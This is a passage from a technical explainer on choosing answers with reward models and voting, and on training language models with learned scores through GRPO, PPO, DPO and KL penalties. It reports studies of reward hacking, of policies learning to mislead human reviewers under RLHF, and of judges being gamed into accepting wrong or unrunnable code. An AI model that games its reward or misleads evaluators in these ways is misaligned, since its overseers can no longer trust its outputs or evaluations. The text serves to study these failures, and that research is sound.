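If the policy solves a problem on 40% of its attempts, about 40 of 100 sampled solutions will be correct. The other 60 may go wrong in different ways, so that the most common wrong answer occurs only about five times. The correct answer then wins the vote by roughly 40 to 5, even though most of the solutions are wrong.

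Voting could fail on the equation x² = 3x, because it is tempting to divide by x and lose the solution x = 0. Suppose 45% of solutions give only x = 3, 40% give both 0 and 3, and the remaining 15% are scattered among other answers. The vote then favours the wrong answer, and more samples make that answer more likely to win. A single solution is correct 40% of the time, a vote over 100 solutions about 29% of the time, and a vote over 1,000 only about 4%.

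A reward model can correct the result on this problem only if it ranks the minority answer higher. In weighted voting, 40 correct solutions with an average score of 2.0 total 80. They beat 45 wrong solutions that average 1.7 (76.5 in total) but lose to 45 that average 1.9 (85.5 in total). If a chat reward model scores the short solution that divides by x as highly as the full solution, the wrong answer still wins.

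The totals also depend on the arbitrary constant C(x) in a Bradley-Terry score. Adding 3 to every score in the favourable example changes the totals to 200 and 211.5, so the wrong answer wins. Subtracting 3 makes most scores negative, and then an answer reached by only one solution beats both popular answers because its total includes only one negative score. Summing exp(r) instead of r avoids this, because adding a constant to every score then multiplies every total by the same factor.

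Best-of-N doesn't depend on the constant, but it relies on a single solution. Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *Majority of the Bests*, analyse a simple model of this. Each correct solution scores one point more than an incorrect one, and every score also includes random noise from an exponential distribution. In terms of the pairwise accuracy a and the share p of correct solutions, their formula for the chance that best-of-N succeeds with unlimited samples becomes:

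p / [p + 2(1 − a)(1 − p)]

For p = 0.4, this gives the following results:

| Pairwise accuracy on the problem | Best-of-N with unlimited samples |
|---|---|
| 50% | 40% |
| 70% | 53% |
| 80% | 63% |
| 90% | 77% |
| 100% | 100% |

A reward model that ranks 80% of pairs correctly would thus still choose a wrong answer more than a third of the time. The exact limits depend on the noise. If very high scores were rarer than in the exponential model, best-of-N would keep improving with more samples, and if they were more common, it would gain less. Best-of-N with ArmoRM reached a similar ceiling on one multiple-choice mathematics question that Qwen2.5-3B solves 30% of the time, where accuracy stayed below 80% even for large N.

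### Chat reward models compared with a plain vote

Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, drew 100 solutions from Llama 3.3 70B for each problem in MATH-500. A single solution was correct 78.0% of the time, and the majority answer 83.0%. Choosing the solution that the top reward model on RewardBench scored highest gave 78.2% accuracy, barely above that of a single solution. Averaging the scores of the ten highest-ranked reward models lowered accuracy to 75.4%. Always choosing a correct solution when there was one would have given 98.6%.

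A reward model could improve on the vote in only 15.6% of the problems, where the correct answer was in the sample but was not the most common. The vote was already right on 83.0%, and the remaining 1.4% had no correct solution in the sample. Best-of-100 scored below the vote, so it must have missed more of the problems the vote got right than it solved among the 15.6%.

On three sets of multiple-choice questions covering science and general knowledge, the reward model's choices did beat the vote by about two to three points. But a high rank on RewardBench evidently didn't carry over to choosing among one model's solutions to MATH-500.

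Rakhsha and colleagues tested all three rules on MATH-500 with 128 solutions per problem. They used three general reward models: ArmoRM, the 3-billion-parameter GRM and the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-V2. The last column shows their own method, described below.

| Policy | Reward model | Vote | Best-of-128 | Weighted vote | Majority-of-the-Bests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | ArmoRM | 60.7% | 51.6% | 62.9% | 62.9% |
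| Llama 3.1 8B | GRM | 60.7% | 56.7% | 63.6% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Skywork-V2 | 60.7% | 54.5% | 65.1% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | ArmoRM | 52.9% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | GRM | 52.9% | 55.0% | 56.2% | 57.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Skywork-V2 | 52.9% | 55.9% | 58.0% | 59.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | ArmoRM | 66.4% | 60.6% | 67.1% | 68.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | GRM | 66.4% | 64.0% | 67.5% | 70.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Skywork-V2 | 66.4% | 63.4% | 68.8% | 69.7% |

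Best-of-128 scored below the vote in seven of the nine combinations, by as much as nine points. Weighted voting scored above the vote in all nine, by 0.7 to 5.1 points. The reported standard errors are about one point, so the smallest gains could be due to chance.

Weighted voting does better because it limits the effect of a single bad score. If 60 solutions agree on the correct answer and 20 on a wrong one, the wrong answer wins only if its solutions' average score is more than three times as high. If the counts are 45 and 40, it needs to be only slightly more than 1.125 times as high. The scores therefore matter most when the vote is close, which is also when the vote is least reliable. In this comparison, with all three policies, the newer Skywork-V2 improved the vote more than ArmoRM did.

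Weighted voting can still fail badly. Weighting by GRM lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 88.2% to 77.8% on GSM8K, and from 75.8% to 36.4% on a test of common-sense questions. Negative scores are a likely cause, because they would favour the rarest answers. On MATH-500, the same voting rule and reward model improved on the unweighted vote, so a setup that works on one test set may fail on another.

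Choosing by score alone is also sometimes more accurate than voting. With ArmoRM, best-of-128 beat the vote on GSM8K by about 3.5 points for both Gemma and Qwen. On the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, it raised Gemma from 50.0% to 60.5%. The policy, the test set and the reward model all affect which rule is better.

### Voting among high-scoring solutions

The gap between best-of-N and a perfect selector is partly due to chance in which solutions are sampled. Rakhsha and colleagues examined 500 MMLU-Pro mathematics problems with solutions from Qwen2.5-3B. On about 175 of them, best-of-64 with ArmoRM was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the sample. If the correct answer is the most common result across many best-of-64 runs, returning the most common result is better than trusting a single run.

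Majority-of-the-Bests does this without generating any new solutions. It draws m solutions at random from the N available, putting each one back before the next draw, and records the answer of the highest-scoring one. It repeats this many times and returns the most common answer. The vote share of each solution also has an exact formula. If the solutions are ranked from lowest score (k = 1) to highest (k = N), solution k has a share of:

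(k/N)^m − ((k − 1)/N)^m

For N = 100 and m = 10, the top solution gets 9.6% of the vote, the top ten get 65%, and the bottom half gets 0.1%. A wrong top solution therefore loses if most of the solutions just below it agree on the correct answer. With m = 1, every solution gets an equal share, as in majority voting. With m = 100, the top solution gets 63% and always wins, as in best-of-N. The shares depend only on the ranks, so the arbitrary constant in the scores has no effect.

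For the equation x² = 3x, under the exponential noise model with many samples and a large m, the correct answer becomes the most common best-of-m result once pairwise accuracy on the problem exceeds about 56%. Best-of-N with the same scorer would succeed only about 43% of the time, and the plain vote would almost always fail. The calculation assumes that the scorer finds the popular mistake no more convincing than other mistakes. If the scorer shares the policy's blind spot, the wrong answer wins every time, whereas best-of-N might occasionally pick the right answer by luck.

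The measured gains are smaller. On MATH-500, Majority-of-the-Bests beat the vote by 2.1 to 6.6 points and best-of-128 by 2.5 to 11.4. It helped little or not at all on GSM8K with Gemma, where best-of-128 already beat the vote.

### Removing rare answers before scoring

*Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) filters answers by frequency. It discards every answer whose share of the samples is below a threshold, then returns the remaining answer whose solutions have the highest average reward-model score. The filter matters because a large sample contains many unusual solutions, and few similar ones appear in a reward model's training data. Among hundreds of rare answers, one will probably score too high.

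The team proves that both simpler rules can fail no matter how many solutions the policy writes. Voting fails if a wrong answer is more common than the correct one. Best-of-N's worst-case loss grows with N when the scorer is inaccurate. Best-of-Majority avoids both worst cases as long as the threshold is low enough to keep the correct answer and the scorer is accurate enough.

The main experiments use AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model trained on mathematics, so the results in the table do not show what a chat reward model can do. The policy is Qwen3-4B, and the ranges cover five thresholds from 0.3% to 1.5%. The best-of-N column also uses average scores for each answer.

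| Test set | N | Vote | Best-of-N (AceMath) | Best-of-Majority (AceMath) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2,000 | 82.7% | 83.6% | 85.3–86.2% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 86.4% | 83.6% | 86.0–87.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 500 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 50.0–56.7% |

AIME is a hard competition for American school students, and the 2024 set has only 30 problems. Voting for the most common answer solved 11 and best-of-N solved 16, so the mathematics-trained scorer picked several correct answers that were not the most common. Best-of-Majority solved between 15 and 17, too close to best-of-N to show an advantage. On MATH-500, where voting was already strong, even this specialised scorer, used alone, did worse.

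A filter can also remove the correct answer. When the researchers allowed ten different answers per AIME problem, the scorer alone included a correct one for 73.3% of the problems. Removing answers that made up less than 1.5% of the samples reduced this to 60.0%. For four of the 30 problems, then, the correct answer occurred in fewer than eight of the 500 samples, which is too few for a vote to select it.

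Di and colleagues repeated the comparison with InternLM2-reward, which is not specialised in mathematics, and reported the same overall conclusion. This suggests the filter also helps weaker scorers, although the gains may differ for a chat reward model.

### Pooling many weak scorers

*Weak Verifiers* tries to improve on the poor results of single reward models by combining 33 open scorers. Its method, Weaver, uses a mix of reward models and LLM judges with up to 72 billion parameters. On the same 100 solutions per MATH-500 problem, Weaver reached 93.4%, compared with 83.0% for the vote and 98.6% for oracle selection.

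Weaver turns each scorer's output into a yes-or-no verdict and drops scorers that give nearly the same verdict every time. It then estimates how reliable the others are from how often they agree. Let π be the share of correct solutions. Suppose scorer i accepts a correct solution with probability ai and an incorrect one with probability bi. If two scorers make their mistakes independently, then:

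P(both accept) = π·ai·aj + (1 − π)·bi·bj

The left side is a count of agreements, so it needs no correctness labels. With 33 scorers there are 528 such pairs and only 66 unknown probabilities, so Weaver can look for the values that fit best. It then combines the verdicts using Bayes' rule. A scorer that accepts 80% of correct solutions and 40% of incorrect ones doubles the odds of correctness when it accepts. One that accepts 60% of correct solutions and 50% of incorrect ones multiplies the odds by only 1.2.

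Weaver's independence assumption fits poorly with the style biases of reward models. If two scorers both favor detailed, well-formatted solutions, they will agree on wrong solutions that have these features, and Weaver can wrongly treat this agreement as evidence of accuracy. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that adding scorers brought diminishing gains, which they attribute partly to shared biases on hard problems.

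Weaver also needs labelled solutions to about 1% of the problems to estimate π and set the cut-offs. Its accuracy on MATH-500 ranged from 83.4% to 93.4% across four ways of filtering out scorers, and the headline result matches the highest figure. A developer with a new set of problems may not find the best filter so easily.

The result shows that a diverse pool of scorers contains far more information about correctness than the top reward model on RewardBench, but not how much of it comes from the chat reward models and how much from the judges. Running the full pool also takes a lot of computation, since scoring 100 solutions with 33 scorers requires 3,300 evaluations per problem. To reduce this, the researchers trained a network with about 400 million parameters to imitate the combined score, and report that it kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy.

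### Thousands of samples

Generating more samples makes it more likely that at least one is correct, but not that a selector will pick a correct one. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) generated 10,000 solutions to each of 128 MATH problems with Llama 3 8B. They tried selecting answers by majority voting, best-of-N and weighted voting, using ArmoRM as the reward model for the last two. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the share of problems with at least one correct solution rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, or about 20 more problems. Over the same range, the accuracy of the selection method that improved most rose from 40.50% to 41.41%, or about one more problem.

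The vote stops improving once the sample is large enough to show which answer the policy gives most often, because further samples just confirm that answer. The reward model could in principle have found the rare correct solutions, but ArmoRM did not, either alone or when its scores weighted the vote.

Brown and colleagues checked whether those correct solutions were recognisable. They read 105 solutions by Llama 3 8B that had reached the listed answer to a GSM8K problem, and found valid reasoning in 96. Three of the other nine belonged to a problem whose answer key was wrong. Even on problems that the model solved at most 10% of the time, 11 of 15 solutions had valid reasoning. A scorer that could follow the steps would therefore have had valid reasoning to find, at least in grade-school mathematics.

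The oracle figure may still exaggerate what a good scorer could recover, because it counts any solution with the right final answer, including lucky guesses, which become more likely over 10,000 attempts. Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million parameters, solved 0.27% of MATH problems on a single attempt but reached the right answer to 57% at least once in 10,000. Many of those correct answers were probably guesses, and a scorer that judged the reasoning should reject them.

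### Why a vote needs short answers

Voting works only if software can identify solutions with the same answer. Suppose 40 of 100 solutions give the correct answer, one half, with 22 writing it as 1/2 and 18 as 0.5, while 30 give the same wrong answer. A script that compares characters would select the wrong answer because it counts 1/2 and 0.5 separately. Di and colleagues avoided this by grouping mathematically equivalent answers before counting them.

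Programs and proofs are much harder to group. With its bug fixed, the commented counting function would do the same job as the terse one, but the two would share hardly a line. Comparing the text of the programs would give each one a single vote, even if all 100 were correct. Valid proofs of a theorem can also use different arguments, and their shared conclusion can't be used to group them because it is already in the question, so every failed proof ends with it too. A reward model can still score these responses, but without matching answers to count, a single inflated score can decide the result.

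## What happens when a model is trained on the score

An inflated score makes best-of-N return one bad answer but doesn't change the policy. Training uses the same scores to change the policy, so a mistake that scores well becomes more common in later answers, including answers to new problems, even if nobody runs the reward model again.

### From choosing answers to changing the policy

In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training method, the policy writes several responses to a prompt and the reward model scores each one. The training program converts each score r into an advantage:

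advantage = (r − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

The algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The next round starts from the updated policy. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older method behind InstructGPT, also reinforces responses that score better than expected, but it uses a second network to estimate the expected score.

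Subtracting the mean removes the arbitrary constant C(x), so a score without a pass mark can still train a policy. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale, so small differences in style can produce large advantages on problems the policy already solves. Suppose all eight responses in a group are correct counting functions. Four have comments and score 2.1, and the other four score 2.0. The mean is 2.05 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the advantages are +1 and −1, as they would be if the gap were ten points. Unit tests would give all eight functions the same reward, so every advantage would be zero and the policy would not change. With a chat reward model, the policy keeps changing on such problems, where only style is left to reward.

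Some of the damage is visible before any training. When Frick and colleagues had reward models choose from up to 32 programs for MBPP-Plus tasks, many of the models chose worse programs as the number of candidates grew, a pattern known as overoptimisation. The researchers note that choosing from 32 responses shifts the output about as far from the original policy as PPO training does.

### What the KL penalty can hold back

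Developers usually limit how far the policy may move. The standard objective subtracts a penalty from the average score:

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy in training, π_ref is a frozen reference copy, usually the policy before training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over responses sampled from π, measured in nats. PPO solves this problem only approximately. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes it as updating the policy step by step to raise the reward while limiting the divergence.

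The objective has a known best solution:

π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

A one-point lead in score therefore multiplies a response's odds by exp(1/β), whether or not the response is correct. In the earlier example of x² = 3x, suppose the policy omits x = 0 on 40% of its attempts and gives both solutions on the rest. If the short wrong answer scores one point higher, training raises its share to 64% with β = 1 and to more than 99.9% with β = 0.1.

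The size of the penalty depends on how often the reference policy already writes a response. If the reference policy makes a mistake 40% of the time and the trained model always makes it, the penalty is log(1/0.4), or 0.92 nats. If the reference policy writes a response once in a million attempts and the trained model always writes it, the penalty is 13.8 nats. The penalty is therefore much better at preventing strange text that happens to score well than at preventing plausible mistakes that the reference policy already makes.

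A simple model also shows why moderate training can help and longer training can hurt. Suppose each problem has one correct and one incorrect answer, whose scores differ by one point. The reward model scores the correct answer higher on some share of the problems and the incorrect one higher on the rest. The table gives the optimal policy's average accuracy for three values of β.

| Accuracy before training | Problems where the correct answer scores higher | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
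|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 69% | 73% | 75% |
| 60% | 50% | 58% | 54% | 50% |
| 90% | 75% | 91% | 88% | 75% |

As the penalty weakens, accuracy approaches the share of problems on which the reward model is right. This improves a weak policy if the reward model is fairly good. A strong policy gains slightly at first and then loses much more, as is usual in overoptimization. A reward model that helped an earlier policy can therefore harm a stronger one trained later.

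The model leaves out a great deal, including how training on one problem affects others. It still suggests that code should get worse before mathematics does, since the 2024 reward models were clearly better than guessing on MATH but often close to guessing on MBPP-Plus.

Developers also differ in how strongly they penalize the policy for drifting from its reference. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a β of 0.001 for a 32-billion-parameter model in the R1-Zero series, and the team replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. At that β, a reward lead of 0.01 points multiplies a response's odds by about 22,000. Replacing the reference also lets the total drift grow without limit, because each new penalty covers only the distance from the newest reference. Such settings are less risky when the reward comes from an answer key than from a learned score.

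### Rising rewards and falling code scores

When DeepSeek trained with a reward model for helpfulness, the reward rose while performance on Codeforces, a website for programming contests, fell. The team calls this reward hacking and attributes it to biases or inaccuracies in the reward model.

Without a comparison run, the curves are consistent with two explanations. The policy may have learned habits that score well but make its programs worse, or training on general prompts may have reduced its programming skill without any exploitation of the score. Either would be a reason not to train a coding model on a helpfulness score alone. The damage did not persist in the released R1, which reached a Codeforces rating of 2029, ahead of 96.3% of human participants.

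Even a modest reward for presentation can lower performance. The DeepSeek team trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without a reward for keeping to one language. The reward made the output easier to read and left mathematics scores about the same, but it slightly lowered the coding score.

In *The Perfect Blend*, Xu, Helenowski and colleagues at Meta (2024) report a larger decline in coding. They trained Llama 3 70B on several tasks at once, including chat, safety, mathematics and code. With PPO, its performance on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming exercises, dropped significantly after a certain number of steps. Stopping early would avoid the drop, but they point out that one stopping point rarely suits every task. For example, the model may still be improving at chat when its programs start to get worse.

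The team also explains why a KL penalty is not enough: it limits the distance from the starting policy but doesn't correct the reward model's errors. In mathematics, for example, the reward model could still give high scores to incorrect solutions. Their alternative, constrained generative policy optimization (CGPO), adds conditions that a response must meet:

maximise: average of r(x, y)

subject to: every response meets all constraints, and KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ a fixed limit

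For a mathematics problem, one constraint is a correct final answer. In each round, the policy writes several responses, and scripts or LLM judges separate those that meet every constraint from those that break at least one. Training then makes high-scoring responses in the first group more likely. Two of the three versions of the method also make low-scoring responses in the second group less likely. A high score therefore no longer makes a polished wrong solution more likely, but it still affects which correct solutions become more likely.

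CGPO kept improving on the coding tests during training. It beat PPO by 5% on HumanEval and by 2% each on MATH and GSM8K. It also beat PPO by 7.4% on AlpacaEval 2, a chat test, so the constraints did not reduce chat quality. The constraints may not explain all of these gains, because the team also introduced new optimisers and gave each task its own settings and reward model. Tests don't remove the problem if the learned score is still a separate source of reward. *ReCode* (2025) warns that a policy can raise the learned part without writing more correct programs.

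In 2022, when chat assistants were new, the InstructGPT team reported broadly similar losses. Their models scored lower on several public language benchmarks after RLHF, and mixing ordinary pretraining text into the training reduced the losses. Those benchmarks mainly covered reading, common sense and translation, and the models were versions of GPT-3, so the result is weak evidence about code and mathematics today.

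### Programs that pass a reviewer's tests

A policy can also become more convincing without becoming more correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested this with people. The study started with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek coding model and problems from APPS, a set of algorithmic programming tasks with about 34 unit tests each. Ten students with Python experience judged programs the model wrote before and after training. They had ten minutes per program, could write and run their own tests, and did not know which version of the model had written it.

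There were too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers used a simple test-based reward to imitate the reviewers. Reviewers in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest APPS tests and 0 otherwise. This reward correlated with the students' verdicts at 0.59, almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63) and more strongly than the full set of tests did (0.49).

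After PPO training, the share of programs the students approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, but the share that were correct barely changed. The students' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. On problems the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong programs they approved rose by 18.3 points. The trained model's programs were harder to read and had fewer of the common errors that people check for. Some passed every test the student wrote but failed the full set of tests.

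The programming experiment is indirect evidence about chat reward models because its reward came from two weak unit tests. In another experiment, Wen and colleagues used a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes to train a language model that answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. Reviewers' approval rose by 9.4 points, again with hardly any gain in correctness. The share of wrong answers that reviewers accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The reviewers had only three minutes for passages of about 5,000 tokens, so they might have caught many of the errors with more time.

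If developers collect new preference labels on the trained policy's answers, the policy's less obvious errors also weaken the next reward model. In the reading task, reviewers accepted 46.7% of wrong answers before training and 70.2% after, so the share they caught fell from 53.3% to 29.8%. That is close to the 29% threshold in the earlier calculation, below which annotators who preferred the polished answer 70% of the time could no longer teach the reward model to rank the correct answer higher. The reading task does not directly measure how well people review code, but it shows how much training can change the share of errors they catch.

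### Nine reward models and one policy

Frick and colleagues tested whether a reward model's benchmark results predict the quality of the policy it trains. They used each of nine general-purpose reward models to train a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the same 8,000 prompts, of which 7,000 came from Chatbot Arena, 500 from MMLU-Pro and 500 from MATH. The base model wrote 16 responses to each prompt. The reward model's highest-scoring response became the preferred one, and the rejected one came from a randomly drawn position in the ranking, which was the same for every reward model.

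The team trained the copies with direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced. For a preferred response y1 and a rejected response y2, its loss is:

loss = −log sigmoid(β × [log(π(y1 | x) / π_ref(y1 | x)) − log(π(y2 | x) / π_ref(y2 | x))])

The DPO loss has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss, but it replaces the score with the policy's change in log-probability from the reference model. Training with DPO makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones, and β controls how strongly it keeps the policy close to the reference.

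Over six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes comparing the nine trained copies with one another and with three unmodified Llama models. The table shows the resulting Arena scores next to each reward model's pairwise accuracy on PPE.

| Reward model used for training | Arena score of the trained policy | MATH | MBPP-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
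| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| ArmoRM | 1189 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| None (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) | 1178 | | |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 0.65 | 0.49 |

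Five of the nine trained policies scored above the original model. Four of those five had confidence intervals entirely above the original's, while ArmoRM's interval overlapped it. The other four policies scored below the original, but were too close to it to count as worse.

Accuracy on human preferences predicted these Arena scores better than accuracy on correctness did. Frick and colleagues explain that people don't always prefer the correct answer. In the clearest example, InternLM2-7B ranked the correct program higher in only 44% of MBPP-Plus pairs, yet the policy trained with it was the third most popular. A developer would have had good reason to choose it to win more votes, but not to get working programs.

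MATH still predicted the votes better than any other single test set. The rank correlation with the Arena scores in the table is about 0.8 for MATH and 0.4 for MBPP-Plus, though with only nine policies the MBPP-Plus correlation could easily be chance. A reward model that is good at mathematics may simply have a stronger base model, which would improve its judgments on chat prompts too.

The team also found that a reward model's scores in its weaker categories predicted the votes better than its average score did. When they summarised each reward model by a low quantile of its category scores for accuracy on human preferences, the correlation with the votes reached 0.80. They suggest that training can exploit a weakness in any one area, which fits the regressions in code at Meta and DeepSeek.

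The experiment measured votes, so it doesn't show whether the more popular policies solved more problems. Using DPO may also have hidden some harm, because the original policy wrote all the training responses in advance and the reward models never scored anything the updated policy wrote. With PPO or GRPO, each round can push the policy further towards responses that the reward model overrates. Frick and colleagues caution that PPO may lead to more overoptimization.

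### LLM judges as the training signal

With an LLM judge, unlike a chat reward model, the developer can ask specifically whether a solution is correct. Experiments with judges show how a policy adapts to an imperfect scorer, but the judges' error rates don't apply to chat reward models.

*Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) used judges to choose between responses from an internal policy, then trained the policy on the resulting pairs with DPO. On AlignBench, a Chinese-language chat benchmark, the score in what appears to be the reasoning category rose from 7.20 to 7.40 with GPT-4o as the judge and to 7.60 with the team's own 32-billion-parameter judge. The column headings seem to be in the wrong order, since the column labelled "reasoning" is exactly the average of the other two. Scores rose in every column, so the reasoning score rose whichever column it is in. But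 GPT-4o also graded the benchmark, so the gains may partly reflect a style that language models prefer.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, compared judge rewards with an answer key instead. Wang trained two Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, using GRPO without a KL penalty. The judges saw a GSM8K problem and a solution but no reference answer. A control run rewarded correct final answers directly. For the three judges from the Qwen 2.5 family, the table shows accuracy on 200 new problems and the share of those answers that the judge accepted.

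| Reward | Policy | Accuracy: before | Accuracy: after 150 steps | Accepted: before | Accepted: after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B judge | 0.5B | 33% | 9% | 68% | 100% |
| 3B judge | 0.5B | 33% | 25% | 57% | 91% |
| 7B judge | 0.5B | 33% | 33% | 47% | 58% |
| Answer key | 0.5B | 33% | 32% | | |
| 1.5B judge | 1.5B | 61% | 43% | 78% | 99% |
| 3B judge | 1.5B | 61% | 59% | 69% | 90% |
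| 7B judge | 1.5B | 61% | 61% | 66% | 78% |
| Answer key | 1.5B | 61% | 65% | | |

As training continued, the judges accepted more answers, but accuracy stayed flat or fell. By the end, the smallest judge accepted nearly all of the 0.5-billion-parameter policy's answers, although only 9% were correct. Training the larger policy with the answer key instead raised its accuracy by 5.4 points on a bigger set of 500 problems, so the same training recipe could improve that policy when the reward was correct. The smaller policy showed no detectable gain with either kind of reward.

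The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted a solution with a single addition error. In the problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but added them up to 31 instead of 41.

Many of the runs nevertheless seemed to make progress. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy, trained with the 3-billion-parameter judge, improved by 23 points in 50 steps when Wang sampled its answers at random according to their probabilities. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, the gain was only 3.5 points and could have been due to chance. The training had mostly concentrated the policy on answers it already favoured. This helps a user who samples a single answer, but the policy has not learned to solve new problems. The same thing happened in the first 50 steps when the answer key supplied the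 reward, so early gains in sampled accuracy don't show whether a reward is sound.

Wang also measured how far the policies had drifted, in KL divergence, when a judge began to accept 30% of the wrong answers it would otherwise have rejected. This happened at 5.0 to 7.3 nats per answer for the smaller policy with the 3-billion-parameter judge, and at 13.5 to 15.8 nats for the larger policy with the 7-billion-parameter judge, in the two runs with measurements. A KL limit of 10 nats would have been too loose in the first case but tight enough in the second, so a limit that works with one judge may not work with another.

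### Code that cannot run

A judge can also miss damage that a syntax check finds immediately. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) repeated an evaluation of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and two versions of it on 421 short programming problems. Both versions had been trained further with GRPO, one with rewards from unit tests and the other with rewards from a strong LLM judge. The original run kept 32 answers per problem, and the repeat generated 128 new ones from the released models on different hardware.

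The table shows the share of answers with no code or invalid Python syntax. Pass@32 is the estimated chance that at least one of 32 answers succeeds, according to either a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge or the unit tests.

| Model | Invalid code: first run | Invalid code: repeat | Judge Pass@32: first run | Judge Pass@32: repeat | Unit-test Pass@32: repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.39% | 0.40% | 95.96% | 96.10% | 42.88% |
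| Trained on unit tests | 0.42% | 63.04% | 95.72% | 92.70% | 26.32% |
| Trained on the judge | 0.42% | 66.90% | 96.67% | 93.95% | 24.73% |

Almost all of the broken programs had an extra or mismatched closing bracket, as in `for i in range(1, len(numbers))):`, which prevents Python from running the file. The judge still accepted 60.56% of the judge-trained model's invalid answers, compared with 83.35% of its valid ones. Because Pass@32 requires only one accepted answer per problem, the judge's overall score barely changed.

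The results do not show that training on a judge broke the code. The model trained on unit tests was damaged almost as badly in the repeat, and both trained models had produced valid code in the first run. Fetanat found no checksums for the model files, and the first run's records don't identify the model files or the text template, so nobody can confirm that both runs used the same models in the same way. A corrupted file or a fault in loading the trained models could still explain the damage. Fetanat also could not verify that each saved verdict for the two trained models belonged to the right answer.

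Some caution is also warranted about the low unit-test scores, because the prompts for 257 of the problems did not give the function name that the tests expected, so a working function with another name failed. When Fetanat supplied the names and generated new answers from the original model, its Pass@128 on those problems rose from 12.45% to 79.38%.

A separate experiment used answers from the original model, so the doubts about the trained models don't apply to it. Fetanat added one extra bracket to these answers and had the same judge grade them again. The judge accepted 84.1% of them before the change and 60.2% after it. Nearly every answer was broken this way and the few others were already invalid, so no program could run, but Pass@32 as scored by the judge was still 91.92%.

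A smaller judge from the same family, with 7 billion parameters, accepted about 30% of the judge-trained model's invalid programs, half as many as the larger judge. Fetanat recommends reporting any judge's score together with the share of answers that pass a syntax check. This check needs no tests and doesn't run the code, but it would also pass the counting function that leaves out the upper limit.

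## Judging proofs, where there is no final answer to match

A proof problem usually states its conclusion in advance, so reaching that conclusion earns nothing by itself. The grader has to check every step. Here is a short proof that the sum of two odd numbers is even:

1. Every odd number equals 2k + 1 for some whole number k.
2. Write both numbers as 2k + 1.
3. Their sum is (2k + 1) + (2k + 1) = 4k + 2 = 2(2k + 1).
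4. This is twice a whole number, so the sum is even.

The claim is true and the algebra is right, but step 2 is invalid because it uses the same k for both numbers. The argument therefore covers 3 + 3 but not 3 + 5. A valid proof writes the numbers as 2j + 1 and 2k + 1 and gets 2(j + k + 1). Testing the claim on examples won't reveal the mistake, because any two odd numbers do have an even sum. But the same step would also "prove" that the sum is always twice an odd number, which is false for 3 + 5 = 8.

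One wrong step invalidates a proof, so small error rates compound. If each step is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, a ten-step proof is valid about 60% of the time.

A proof can have these faults and still reach the correct final answer. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 proofs by six language models, graded by 13 experts in olympiad mathematics. On competition problems with a final answer, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were similarly accurate. When the graders also required a valid proof, Gemini lost about 8% of its accuracy and o3 lost almost 30%. Only 59.5% of o3's answers contained a correct proof.

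The proof about odd numbers is informal, so a reader has to judge it. Lean can check the following formal proof, which shows that if a < b and b < c, then a < c:

```lean
theorem ex2 (h1 : a < b) (h2 : b < c) : a < c :=
  lt_trans h1 h2
```

The two assumptions are `h1` and `h2`, and `lt_trans` chains them together. Swapping `h1` and `h2` breaks the chain, so Lean rejects the proof.

### Ranking Lean proofs without the checker

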